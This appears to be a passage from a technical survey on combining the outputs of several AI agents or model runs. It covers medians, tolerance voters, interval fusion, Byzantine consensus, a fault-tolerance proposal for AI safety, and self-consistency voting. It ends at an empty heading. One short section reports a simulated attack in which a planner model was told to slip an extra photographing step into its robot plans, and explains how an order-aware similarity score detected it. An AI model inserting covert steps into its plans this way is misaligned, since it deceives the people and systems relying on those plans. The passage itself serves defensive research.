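*Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann, 2026) converts each answer into a structure, such as a set of facts, and builds the answer with the lowest risk, even if no sample contains it. Its formulas show how distance rules relate to voting. If any difference between two answers counts as 1, the best answer is the most frequent one, as in plurality voting. With Hamming distance on sets, the best answer includes each item that at least half of the samples contain. This is majority voting on each step, and it can produce the infeasible combinations described earlier. In tests on question answering, summarization and translation, the newly built answers beat standard methods, including picking the best sample. Those tasks are more forgiving than repair plans, whose combined steps have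 to work when run on a server.

Tomov and colleagues also use a high minimum risk as a warning sign. The correct answer's average distance to the samples can't be smaller than the closest answer's. For the seven agents, that minimum is 8/7, so whatever the correct answer is, they are wrong about at least 1.14 of the three questions on average. A low minimum doesn't show that the agents are right, because they may all make the same mistakes.

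### Tests on robot plans

*Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies medoid selection to robot arms in simulation. Before each short series of movements, its system, KeyStone, draws 4 or 16 candidates from the model. If the candidates form one compact group, KeyStone executes their medoid. Otherwise, it divides them into two groups and executes the medoid of the larger one. It never averages movements, because averaging a path that passes an obstacle on the left with one that passes it on the right produces a path that hits the obstacle.

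KeyStone raised the success rate for all seven combinations of model and task set, by 1.0 to 13.3 percentage points. The largest gain was from 50.0% to 63.3%, but it shrank to 0.5 points with a distance measure that ignores the size of movements. On five other tasks, KeyStone reached 64.4%, against 58.0% for a single sample and 66.0% for a selector that needs hundreds of hours of GPU training. If most candidates are wrong in the same way, KeyStone picks one of them and may fail more often than a single random sample would.

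In *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund, 2026), four language models from different companies wrote plans for three factory robots. The system scores each plan by its similarity to the others, multiplies that score by the model's reputation, which is based on the similarity of its past plans, and selects the plan with the highest result. To simulate an attack, the researchers told one model to always add photographing the object to its plan. Two common text measures, which largely ignore the order of steps, barely separated the altered plans from the rest. A measure based on the longest series of steps that two plans share in the same order did separate them, and the attacker's reputation fell. The test covered only 30 tasks, each with a single correct plan, and one fairly crude attack. On harder tasks,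 the reputation score could penalize a model that is often right when the others are wrong.

### Searching for the nearest valid plan

With k yes-or-no questions there are at most 2ᵏ candidates. A computer can check them one by one for the web service, which has 8, or for 20 questions, which give about a million, but 50 questions give around 10¹⁵. The general problem is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. Endriss reports that it is among the hardest problems a computer could solve quickly if given instant answers to a small number of NP-complete questions. Jamroga and Slavkovik show that checking a proposed winner takes only two such questions, whether the candidate is consistent and whether a better one exists, as long as the distance is easy to compute. They also construct an artificial distance for which no program can always identify the winner. Slavkovik calls the amount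 of computation required a strong shortcoming of judgment aggregation, but notes that people have found workable methods for other computationally demanding problems in logic.

For plans with ordered steps, Saetti and Scala leave the search to existing planning software, which finds the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal. They rewrite the task so that cost equals distance from an input plan:

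1. Each action in the input plan is free, up to the number of times it occurs there.
2. Any other action, or any extra repetition, costs 1.
3. Once the new plan is complete, the planner pays 1 for each input action it didn't use.

A solution's score is the number of actions it adds plus the number it drops. This is the multiset distance defined earlier, so the solution with the lowest score is the valid plan closest to the proposals.

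Their version for several input plans adds a first step, not counted in the distance, in which the planner chooses which plan to adapt, so it minimizes the distance to the nearest input plan rather than the total distance to all of them. That suits a library of plans that experts have already approved, where staying close to any one of them is enough. For disagreeing agents it has the weakness described above, since a plan close to one outlier scores as well as a plan close to six agents' proposals. One could minimize the total distance by penalizing each action by the number of proposals that lack it and each omission by the number that contain it, but Saetti and Scala didn't test this.

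They tested their method on problems from a 2018 planning competition, after changing the starting situation by one, two or five random actions. With a simple planner, repair solved 193 problems and planning from scratch solved 181. With a stronger planner, Delfi, repair solved 222 and planning from scratch solved 243. Repair did relatively well after one random action and worse after five, when less of the old plan was still useful. Repaired plans were much closer to the input plan. In one group of problems, their average distance from it was 3, compared with 35 for plans made from scratch. Given five input plans, repair solved fewer problems, 173 with the simple planner and 181 with Delfi. Faster planners that don't guarantee the nearest plan were less reliable. On a construction task, one of them produced plans that were further from the input when repairing (1,028 on average) than when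 planning from scratch (683).

### When the closest plan is a bad plan

Novaro and colleagues prove that their majority rules can return an outcome that meets no agent's goal, using the same pattern of votes as the database example above. They consider this less important if the purpose is to find a compromise. That is reasonable for a day trip, where two of three sights may please everyone a little, but not for a repair, where combining half of one fix with half of another may fix nothing. For repairs, the medoid is usually safer unless a program can check every constraint that matters.

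The rule also inherits any flaw in its distance measure. Hamming distance counts every question equally, and the result for the web service depends on this. If the action counts w times as much as each premise, the total distance to the proposals is 4 + 4w for rolling back and 7 + 3w for accepting only one premise. When w is greater than 3, the owners no longer roll back. Listing the action in four different wordings has the same effect, so whoever writes the questions can still influence the answer.

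Unequal weights can also be useful. With equal weights, wrongly deleting the backups counts as much as forgetting to notify customers, so a plan can be close to every proposal and still contain a step that ruins it. The owners can give irreversible steps a much higher weight, or exclude any plan with an irreversible step that most agents left out. They have to decide this themselves, because the proposals don't show how much worse one mistake is than another.

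## Median and tolerance voters

When each plan is a single number, the plan with the smallest total distance to the proposals is the median, the middle value once the numbers are in order. The seven agents proposed diverting 10, 20, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent of traffic. The median is 25, and its distances to the proposals add up to 105 points. Every other figure has a larger total. Engineers who build flight controls and power plants also use the median as one of several voters, which are programs or circuits that reduce several readings to one.

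### Correct readings that differ

Safety-critical systems often run the same job on several modules (sensors, computers or programs) so that a single failure does no harm. In N-version programming, for example, N teams separately write a program from the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

If the modules should return identical outputs, the voter can require an exact match. *Voting with Dynamic Threshold Values for Real-Time Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Tokhi and Taghvaei, 2005) describes cases where this fails even though every module works. Sensors pick up noise, computers cut off analog readings at some digit, and programs from different teams round their results differently. Such systems need an inexact voter, which counts outputs as agreeing when they lie within a set tolerance of each other.

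The voter itself can be the weak point. Butler (2008) reports in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance* that most problems in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter aircraft, came from defects in the logic that managed the redundant parts. This is a reason to prefer simple voters.

### Four voters

Karimi, Zarafshan and colleagues (2012), in *Exact Parallel Plurality Voting Algorithm for Totally Ordered Object Space Fault-Tolerant Systems*, credit four general-purpose voters to Lorczak, Caglayan and Eckhardt (1989), in *A theoretical investigation of generalized voters for redundant systems*. For numbers, they work as follows:

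- Majority: find a group that contains more than half of the values and whose members all lie within the tolerance of one another. Return a value from that group, or nothing if there is no such group.
- Plurality: do the same with the largest group, even if it contains less than half of the values.
- Median: sort the values and return the middle one. This needs an odd number of values.
- Weighted average: multiply each value by a weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. Equal weights give the ordinary mean.

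| Voter | Result for the seven traffic figures |
|---|---|
| majority, tolerance 10 | the group 20, 20, 25, 30 |
| majority, tolerance 5 | none |
| plurality, tolerance 5 | the group 20, 20, 25 |
| median | 25 |
| mean | 32.9 |

Requiring every member of a group to agree with every other prevents the chains of near-equal plans described earlier. The voter still has to reduce the group to one value. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues mention random choice, the average and the median. For the majority group, the average is 23.75 and the median is 22.5.

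If a majority of the values agree within the tolerance, the median agrees with all of them too. Fewer than half of the values lie on each side of the median, so a majority group either includes the median or has members on both sides of it, which puts the median within the tolerance of every member. The main difference is that a majority voter can return no answer. *A Novel Family of Weighted Average Voters for Fault-Tolerant Computer Control Systems* (Latif-Shabgahi, Hirst and Bennett) separates voters that need agreement from voters that always return a value. A controller that must set a valve many times a second may need the second kind, while the owners of a web service usually have time to ask again.

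The weights in an average can depend on how close each value is to the others. A common formula, which Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues attribute to Lorczak, is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + ∏ (dᵢⱼ / β)²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between values i and j, β is a tolerance, and the product runs over all the other values j. With β = 10, the proposal of 90 gets almost no weight and the result is 21.2.

However, the formula gives exact duplicates the full weight of 1, no matter how far they are from the other values, because the distance between them is zero and so the product is zero. If the agent that proposed 35 proposes 90 instead, the two 90s weigh as much as the two 20s, and the result rises to 55, while the median stays at 25.

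Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues replace the product with an average. Each pair of values gets an agreement score of 1 / (1 + (dᵢⱼ / a)^q), where a is the distance at which agreement falls to one half and q controls how steeply it falls. A value's weight is its average agreement with the others. With a = 10 and q = 2, the voter returns 24.2 for the traffic figures, or 32.2 if there is a second 90. In simulations with three modules and small lasting errors, this voter gave 1% to 12% more correct outputs than Lorczak's. They consider weighted averages more trustworthy than the median, which returns one of the inputs. But their simulated errors were random, and a few agents that repeat the same wrong number distort an average more than they distort the median.

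### Setting the tolerance

According to Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues, no formula gives the right tolerance, so designers rely on rules of thumb and their knowledge of the application. A gap of 1 is large between readings of 1, 2 and 3 but small between 120, 121 and 122, so the researchers let the tolerance grow with the size of the expected values. In their flight example, it is 0.5 for takeoff and landing, when the values are small, and about 2.9 for cruising. For readings of 7, 7.8 and 6.2, the voter finds no agreement with a fixed tolerance of 0.6 but gives the correct output of 7 with a scaled tolerance of 1.25. But for readings of 2.8, 3.4 and 4, it accepts a usable value with the fixed tolerance and rejects it with the scaled one, which is 0.5.

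They also compared the two approaches in 10,000 simulated votes on values between 50 and 150, using a fixed tolerance of 0.5 and a scaled one of 1% of the value. With random errors of up to 1, the scaled voter did 23% better at avoiding wrong outputs and about 27% better at producing correct ones. This comparison favors the scaled voter because the researchers counted an output as correct if its error was within the voter's own tolerance, which was 0.5 for the fixed voter but up to 1.5 for the scaled one. This difference does not affect the finding that both voters produced fewer wrong outputs but also fewer correct ones with five modules than with three, because three values have to agree instead of two.

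For the web service, the tolerance should depend on how the share of traffic affects the spare servers. If they handle 20% and 30% of the traffic equally well, a tolerance of 10 points is reasonable. If they start to fail at 28%, that tolerance would merge a safe plan with a harmful one.

### What the median withstands

The median of seven values stays within the range of the correct ones even if up to three are arbitrarily wrong. If the median itself is wrong, at most two others are, so at least one of the three values on each side is correct, and the median lies between two correct values. Butler gives this argument for three modules and one fault. In general, 2f + 1 values are enough to withstand f wrong ones. If four of the seven values are wrong, the faulty agents can set the result.

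Ao, Wang and colleagues point out in *On Precision Bound of Distributed Fault-Tolerant Sensor Fusion Algorithms* that one faulty input can move the mean without limit. Percentages stop at 100, but one agent can still shift the average of seven by up to 14 points. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the f highest and f lowest values before averaging. For the traffic figures, dropping one value from each end gives 26, and dropping two gives 25.

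The guarantee only keeps the median within the range of the working agents' values, which may be wide. If the agents that proposed 25, 30 and 90 all become faulty and report 100, the median rises from 25 to 35, the highest figure from a working agent. The median also doesn't reflect how far out an outlier is, even when the outlier is right, so if the 90 is a justified warning, the owners will miss it unless they read that agent's reasons.

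Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Voting Aggregation Leads to (Interval) Median*, offer another justification for the median. They require that if most estimates have some property, the result should have it too. No result can meet this requirement for every property. Six of the seven traffic figures differ from 25, five differ from 20, and most differ from any other number, so every possible result is ruled out. But the requirement can be met if it applies only to lower and upper bounds. Four of the seven figures are at least 25 and four are at most 25, so the result must be 25.

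The median also removes a reason to lie. Suppose each agent wants the result to be as close as possible to its ideal figure. The agent that wants 35 would like to raise the median, but any report of 25 or more leaves it at 25, and a lower report can only reduce it. Similarly, agents that want less than 25 can only leave the median unchanged or raise it by misreporting, and the agent at 25 already has what it wants. Under the mean, the agent that wants 35 could report 50 and get exactly 35.

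This protection depends on each agent preferring nearer results to farther ones on each side of its ideal. An agent that wants 35 might prefer 20 to 25, perhaps because spare servers come in blocks that each carry 20% of the traffic. It could then get 20 by reporting 20.

### Voting with ranges

A single number doesn't show how sure an agent is. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, has each sensor return a range that should contain the true value, and counts a sensor as faulty if its range misses. Suppose four agents estimate how much of the traffic the spare servers can carry:

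| Agent | Range, in percent |
|---|---|
| A | 10–25 |
| B | 15–45 |
| C | 20–34 |
| D | 35–50 |

Let n be the number of agents and f the largest number that may be faulty, here 4 and 1. The method finds the smallest and largest values that lie in at least n − f ranges, in this case three:

1. Sort all the endpoints.
2. Go through them in ascending order, adding 1 to a count where a range begins and subtracting 1 where a range ends. The count first reaches 3 at 20, which is the lower end of the result.
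3. Do the same in descending order. The count reaches 3 at 25, which is the upper end.

The result is 20–25. In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used a computer to prove that the result always contains the true value if no more than f agents are faulty. Every working agent's range contains the true value, and at least n − f agents are working, so the true value lies in at least n − f ranges. The result runs from the smallest such value to the largest, so it must contain the true value.

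The method can also reveal faulty agents. D's range doesn't touch the result, so if only one agent is wrong, it must be D. If no value lies in n − f ranges, more than f agents are faulty. For example, widening each of the seven traffic figures by 5 points in both directions gives seven ranges. At most four of them overlap, and only at 25, so at least three must be wrong.

The precision of the result depends on how many sensors are faulty. Marzullo proved that if fewer than a third are faulty, the result is no wider than the range of some working sensor. If half or more may be faulty, their readings can make it arbitrarily wide.

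Owners who get a range instead of a number have to decide how to use it. In Marzullo's example, a pressure valve meant to prevent an explosion should open if any value in the range exceeds the limit, even though it will sometimes open needlessly. A catalyst that is safe only above a minimum pressure should be added only if every value in the range is above that minimum. By the same logic, the owners of the web service should divert no more than the lower end of the range, 20% of the traffic.

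Suppose agent D lowers its estimate by two points, from 35–50 to 33–48. B, C and D now overlap between 33 and 34, so the upper end of the result jumps from 25 to 34. Either A or D must be wrong, but the ranges don't show which, so a sound result has to allow for either possibility. Rushby notes that such a jump could jolt a machine's controls.

Schmid and Schossmaier's fix, which Rushby also describes, uses the (f + 1)-th largest lower end and the (f + 1)-th smallest upper end. For f = 1, the second-largest lower end is 20 and the second-smallest upper end is 34, so the result is 20–34 both before and after D's change. The result contains the true value because at most f agents can give a lower end above it, so the (f + 1)-th largest can't be above it, and the same argument works for the upper ends. Small changes in the inputs now cause only small changes in the result. However, the range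 is less precise, at 14 points wide compared with 5 under the earlier method before D's change. Schmid and Schossmaier proved that no method without such jumps can give a narrower range.

**A single number from ranges.** The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, which Ao and colleagues describe, also returns a single estimate. It keeps every stretch that at least n − f ranges cover and averages the midpoints of these stretches, weighting each by the number of ranges that cover it. In an example with five sensors, one of them faulty, three stretches remain:

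| Stretch | Midpoint | Ranges that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–2.7 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 2.7–2.8 | 2.75 | 5 |
| 2.8–3.2 | 3.0 | 4 |

The estimate is (4 × 2.1 + 5 × 2.75 + 4 × 3.0) / 13 ≈ 2.63. The width of a stretch does not affect its weight, so the middle one has the most weight even though it is by far the narrowest.

Averaging can also produce a value that is impossible if at most one agent is faulty. Before agent D's change, the only stretch is 20–25 and the estimate is 22.5. Afterwards, there are two stretches, 20–25 and 33–34, each covered by three ranges, and the estimate is 28. Only B's and C's ranges include 28, so it can't be the true value unless two agents are faulty.

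### When correct programs take different branches

A tolerance helps when correct outputs are close together, but they aren't always. In *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) show that correct programs can produce completely different outputs if they compare rounded numbers. Suppose an agent should recommend a rollback if the risk of losing data is below 5%, and a patch otherwise. One agent calculates a risk of 4.9% and another 5.1%. These estimates agree within any sensible tolerance, yet the first agent plans a rollback and the second a patch. No tolerance on the finished plans can reconcile them, because their steps and settings refer to different jobs. Brilliant and colleagues proved that N-version systems can't rule this out, so a vote can fail even when every program works.

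*A new adjudicator for fault tolerant software applications correctly resulting in multiple solutions* (Pullum, 1993) describes such multiple correct results as one of the main obstacles to using these systems in practice. Such results can also arise because the task itself has several solutions, as when one agent repairs the new release and another goes back to the old one.

One remedy is to vote before the branch. The owners can ask all seven agents to estimate the risk, take the median, and compare it with the 5% limit once. For a single comparison, this gives the same answer as a majority vote on whether the risk is below 5%, because the median is below the limit exactly when most of the estimates are. The advantage is that the owners can then announce the result and ask every agent to plan a rollback, so a voter can compare the settings in those plans. But the owners need to know in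 advance which comparison will divide the agents.

Another remedy is to avoid voting. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a proposal by Ammann and Knight to run one program on slightly altered inputs, since programs often fail only in special cases. If several copies run at once, a voter has to reconcile the outputs of copies that took different branches. A retry block instead runs a single copy and tests its output. If the output fails, the system alters the input slightly and runs the program again. Any correct output is acceptable, so it doesn't matter which branch the program took. This works for plans only if a program can test them before anyone carries them out.

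### Plans with several numbers

Plans often contain several numbers that have to fit together. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, show why voting on each number separately can fail. ("Byzantine" is the engineering term for faulty agents that may do anything, including sending different messages to different recipients.) In their example, four agents each propose three shares that add up to 1. One could think of them as the shares of traffic for three data centers. One agent is faulty, and the other three propose:

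| | First share | Second share | Third share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Possible result | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Working agents proposed each number in the result, but half of the traffic is left unassigned. The same thing would happen without the fault, because the median of the three honest proposals for each share is already 1/6. Here the owners could double every share to 1/3, but rescaling won't fix violations of other kinds of constraints.

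Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest proposals, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For two proposals the hull is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. Any weighted average of shares that add up to 1 also adds up to 1, so a result in the hull assigns all of the traffic.

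Nobody knows which agents are honest, so the method looks for a point that lies in the hull of every group of n − f proposals. At least one of these groups contains only honest agents, so the point also lies in the honest hull. Such a point doesn't always exist. Suppose each plan consists of two numbers, three proposals form a triangle, and one agent may be faulty. Each group then has two proposals, so the point would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, which have no point in common. With a fourth proposal, such a point always exists. If one proposal lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the method can use that proposal. Otherwise, the four form a quadrilateral, and the method can use the point where its diagonals cross. In both cases, the point lies in the hull of the remaining three proposals whichever one is left out.

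For plans with d numbers, Vaidya and Garg proved that the number of agents must be at least

max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1)

and that this is enough if messages arrive on time. The term 3f + 1 is there because the agents exchange proposals among themselves, and a faulty agent can tell each of the others something different. If the owners collect all the proposals in one place, only the second term matters, and for d = 1 it is the 2f + 1 that the median needs. Seven agents can then withstand the following numbers of faulty agents:

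| Numbers in the plan | Owners collect the proposals | Agents exchange them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Only numbers that can vary freely count toward d. In the example with three shares, the third follows from the first two, so d is 2 and four agents are enough to withstand one fault, provided the system rejects proposals that don't add up to 1. A repair plan with ten independent settings would need 12 agents to withstand one fault. If messages can be late by any amount, the agents can only agree approximately, and at least (d + 2)f + 1 agents are needed.

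### Weaker requirements

The hull requirement has a second drawback. In *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, Cambus and Melnyk (2023) study how close a result can get to the average of the honest proposals, comparing each method with the best possible one that works without information about which agents are faulty. They prove that for a plan with d numbers, a method confined to the hull can do at least 2d times worse, which is 20 times worse for ten numbers. If each number only has to lie between the lowest and highest honest proposals for it, and fewer than a third of the agents are faulty, there is a method that does at most 2√d times worse, or about 6 times for ten numbers. However, the three shares of 1/6 satisfied this weaker requirement.

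*Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) replaces the hull with a ball. The result must lie within √6 ≈ 2.45 radii of the center of the smallest ball that contains all the honest proposals. The method works with any number of settings as long as fewer than a third of the agents are faulty. In each round, every agent draws the smallest ball around each sufficiently large group of proposals, enlarges these balls until they all overlap, and moves to the center of the overlap. The radius of the ball around the honest agents' positions shrinks by at least 13% per round, so about 32 rounds reduce it to 1% of its original size.

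This suits tasks in which a nearby answer is good enough. Milentijević and Schmid mention sensor measurements, clock corrections and the adjustments that computers exchange when they train a model together. It offers less for plans with strict constraints. In the example with three shares, the ball is centered at 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and has a radius of about 0.41. The infeasible result of 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 is 0.29 from the center, so it lies inside the ball even before any enlargement. The guarantee alone would also allow three shares of −0.2.

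### When the average of two good plans is a bad one

Vaidya and Garg's guarantee of a feasible result assumes that every weighted average of feasible plans is itself feasible. This is true of traffic shares but not of many other plans. In the earlier example of a robot and an obstacle, half of the agents might propose steering left and half steering right. The hull of their proposals then includes steering straight into the obstacle, even though no agent is faulty.

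Yes-or-no steps have the same problem, because nobody can carry out half a rollback. Rounding each step to yes or no doesn't help, since that amounts to taking a majority vote on each step, which failed earlier.

When an odd number of agents each propose one number, the median is always one of the proposals. When they each propose several numbers, the medians may come from different agents and form a plan that no agent proposed. It is safer to choose the branch first, such as steering left or right, and then combine the numbers only from the agents that chose it. However, each median then uses fewer values and tolerates fewer wrong ones. If four of seven agents steer left, the median of their four angles tolerates only one wrong value, while the median of all seven would tolerate three.

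### Fault-tolerant consensus for AI modules

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose to apply these engineering methods to AI systems. They would run at least 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input to withstand f faulty ones, and carry out an action only if a quorum, a required number of modules, agrees on it. With four modules and one possible fault, the quorum is three. They recommend modules with different designs and training data, because the count assumes that no more than f of them fail together.

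deVadoss and Artzt's main precedent is the Space Shuttle, which had four computers running the same software and a fifth with independently written software as a backup. If one of the four disagreed, the other three could outvote it. Identical programs with identical inputs should return identical outputs, so a disagreement is good evidence of a fault, but AI agents can disagree even when all of them are right. deVadoss and Artzt recognize that AI outputs may be hard to compare, and suggest two solutions.

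The first is to reduce every output to a common decision space, such as a short list of commands. This makes exact voting possible, but someone has to choose the list, and the vote covers only what is on it. If seven plans all become "divert traffic", the vote is unanimous even though the amounts they specify range from 10% to 90%.

The second is to have one module act as leader and propose an output, which the others check. If a quorum accepts the output, the system adopts it. Otherwise, another module becomes the leader. This suits plans better because a module can accept a plan that it wouldn't have written. It also works when modules favor different branches, since a module that would have patched the release may still judge the rollback to be sound.

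However, this gives the leader a lot of influence. Suppose the seven agents use this method for the traffic figure, with a quorum of five, and each accepts any proposal within 10 points of its own. A leader that proposes 20, 25 or 30 gets exactly five acceptances, counting its own, while one that proposes 10, 35 or 90 fails. The first acceptable proposal wins, so the result depends on which agent leads first. The consensus protocol ensures that all working modules adopt the same proposal, but not that it is the best one available.

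For five modules with one possible fault, deVadoss and Artzt suggest that a quorum of three or four approvals could be enough to act. Three are too few if the modules exchange votes, because two groups of three may share only one member. If that member is faulty, it can approve one plan with the first group and a conflicting plan with the second. Any two groups of four share at least three members, at least two of which are working. How large a quorum should be for risky actions is a separate question that depends on the harm a mistake would do.

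The approach also tends to treat dissent as a fault. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a harmless plastic bag and one classifies it as a person. The car drives on, and they present this as the system working correctly. That is true if the object is a bag, but if it is a person, the vote has overruled the only module that was right. Braking for a bag is usually a much smaller mistake than hitting a person, so a vote that weights both errors equally is poorly suited to this decision. deVadoss and Artzt do discuss this trade-off, and note that a strict majority can miss a danger that only one specialized module detects.

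They also acknowledge that tolerating even one fault takes about four times the computation, and that modules with the same flawed objective could agree on a bad decision. They report no experiment. A test would have to measure how often working AI modules reach a quorum on a real task, and how often the module they outvote is right.

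## Majority voting over many runs of a model

Users of language models often start by running one model several times on the same question and taking the most common answer, which is simpler than using a consensus protocol. A team led by Xuezhi Wang introduced this method in 2022 as self-consistency. It suits questions with a short answer, such as a number. Votes are harder to count when each answer is a series of actions, and voting often helps less.

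### Self-consistency

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and run it several times with some randomness so that the reasoning varies.
2. Extract the final answer from each text, for example the number after the word "Answer".
3. Count identical answers and return the most frequent one.

*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) summarizes the idea behind majority voting as the assumption that different lines of reasoning reach the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. Plurality voting over many runs finds the right option when this assumption holds. If one wrong answer comes up more often than the correct one, extra runs make the wrong answer more likely to win.

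The gains from majority voting can be modest. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, gave a small model 50 school math problems. The model solved 39 with one run per problem, 41 with four runs and 42 with eight.

Self-consistency is a conclusion-based procedure because it counts the final answers and discards the reasoning. If the seven agents were runs of one model, self-consistency would therefore reject the rollback. The owners could instead hold a premise-based vote by extracting each run's judgments on p and q from the same texts.

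### Free-form answers and programs

Universal self-consistency, which Moghe and Chin also describe, handles free-form answers by replacing the vote count with a model's judgment. The model reads all the responses and picks the one most consistent with the others. This resembles choosing the medoid, but without a defined distance. The owners don't have to extract answers or set a similarity threshold, but they get no vote totals to inspect and can't easily tell whether the model chose the most typical plan or the best-written one.

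Programs allow a stricter test. Two programs can do the same job without sharing a line of code, so a system can run them all on the same inputs and group those that produce the same outputs. The grouping depends on which inputs are used. For example, two sorting programs may agree on every ordinary list, but one may crash on an empty list.

Moghe and Chin use outputs in this way for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Their system writes several candidate programs and treats those that predict the same output for the new grid as duplicates. It then ranks the candidates by how many of the example pairs they reproduce and submits the best two. The system solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles, compared with 15.5% when the same model answered directly.

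The ranking achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the same candidates would have. So when a system can test its candidates, the main difficulty may be producing a correct one rather than choosing between them. The web service's owners could run each plan on a copy of the system and group the plans by the resulting state. But a copy without real traffic won't reveal faults that appear only under load.

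### Voting over agent runs

Some agent tasks take many actions but end in a short answer, so the system can count the answers and ignore the actions that led to them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 200 questions, each requiring facts from two documents mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. The agent could search for titles, open a document or give its answer. Four models attempted every question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. On average, ten runs of the same question produced between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

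| Model | One run | Vote of 3 runs | Vote of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% |

Mehta contrasts the gains from three runs, at most 2 percentage points, with the 5 to 17 points that Xuezhi Wang's team reported for questions that a model answers in a single response. The older experiments used different tasks and much weaker models, so part of the difference may not be due to the use of agents.

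Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong action commits the agent to a wrong path. If most runs begin with the same misleading search, they read the same irrelevant document and return the same wrong answer, so voting cannot correct it. The errors fit this explanation. Of Claude's errors, 61% came on questions where its ten runs took at most two different routes, compared with 25% of errors for Llama, which gained the most from voting.

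But this explanation remains a hypothesis because, as Mehta acknowledges, the data can't establish a cause. A model that misreads a question would also repeat the same wrong answer, whatever it searched for first. Agreement between runs at the second step barely predicted whether the majority answer was right, scoring between 0.49 and 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the repeated answers marked wrong were correct answers in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". Mehta gained more by answering only when three runs agreed.

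Li and colleagues, whose agents failed to pick out their own correct runs, report larger gains from voting on harder tasks. The last column below gives the share of tasks for which at least one of four runs was correct:

| Model and task | One run | Vote of 4 runs | Best of 4 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, search | 26.6% | 34.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, search | 20.1% | 22.9% | 29.7% |
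| Qwen3-235B, coding | 22.5% | 30.3% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, coding | 18.0% | 26.7% | 28.5% |

Across five models, majority voting added 3 to 8 points on search tasks, while always choosing the best run would have added 8 to 13. On coding tasks, voting added 4 to 13 points out of a possible 7 to 18. With 8 and 16 runs, the best run's score kept rising, but the score from voting leveled off.

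These figures may overstate how much counting votes helps. With only two runs, DeepSeek-V3.2's "majority" on search tasks was right 33.7% of the time. Two votes either agree or tie, so breaking ties at random would give the average accuracy of the two runs, which could have been about 30% at most. Some other information probably helped to break the ties.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, ran several teams of agents in parallel on 165 research tasks. Each team had a coordinator and specialists for web pages, files and code. A model then read the teams' logs and gave a final answer. With three teams, this method solved about nine more tasks than a single team did, and with five teams about eleven more. It often did better than a majority vote and never did worse, but it still fell short of the best run. Zhang and colleagues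 suggest that models have trouble finding errors hidden in long logs.

They also tried to make the teams' plans more diverse by asking for a new plan that differed from the earlier ones. On the easiest tasks, this took longer and solved fewer tasks than simply asking for a plan several times. Some of the new plans included steps that served only to make them different.

### Whole plans or single steps

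A repair plan doesn't end in a short answer, so the owners have to vote on the plan itself. They can collect complete plans and pick the most common one, or they can vote on the next step, carry it out, and vote again.

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each step has one correct action, and a run gets each step right with probability 0.95. A single run gets the whole plan right with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. If seven runs vote on every step, the probability that a majority (at least four) gets a given step wrong is about 0.0002. All 20 steps are then right with probability 0.9998²⁰, or more than 99%.

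| Method | Probability that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| one run | 36% |
| seven complete plans, more than half identical and right | 21% |
| seven complete plans, most common one wins, wrong plans never match | 80% |
| seven votes on each step | 99.6% |

All three voting methods generate the same 140 steps. Voting on complete plans wastes most of them, because a run that gets one of its 20 steps wrong adds no vote for the correct plan. When the runs vote on each step separately, that run's other 19 steps still count.

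The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **A known state.** Every run must know what the earlier steps have done. If a backup failed without an error message, all seven runs may vote for a next step that relies on it.
- **Comparable steps.** The system must recognize that "restart the servers" and "reboot all machines" are votes for the same action.
- **Independent errors.** If all seven runs make the same mistake whenever one of them does, the probability falls back to 36%.
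- **One correct action per step.** Where two strategies could both work, the right next step depends on which one the group is following.

### A million steps without an error

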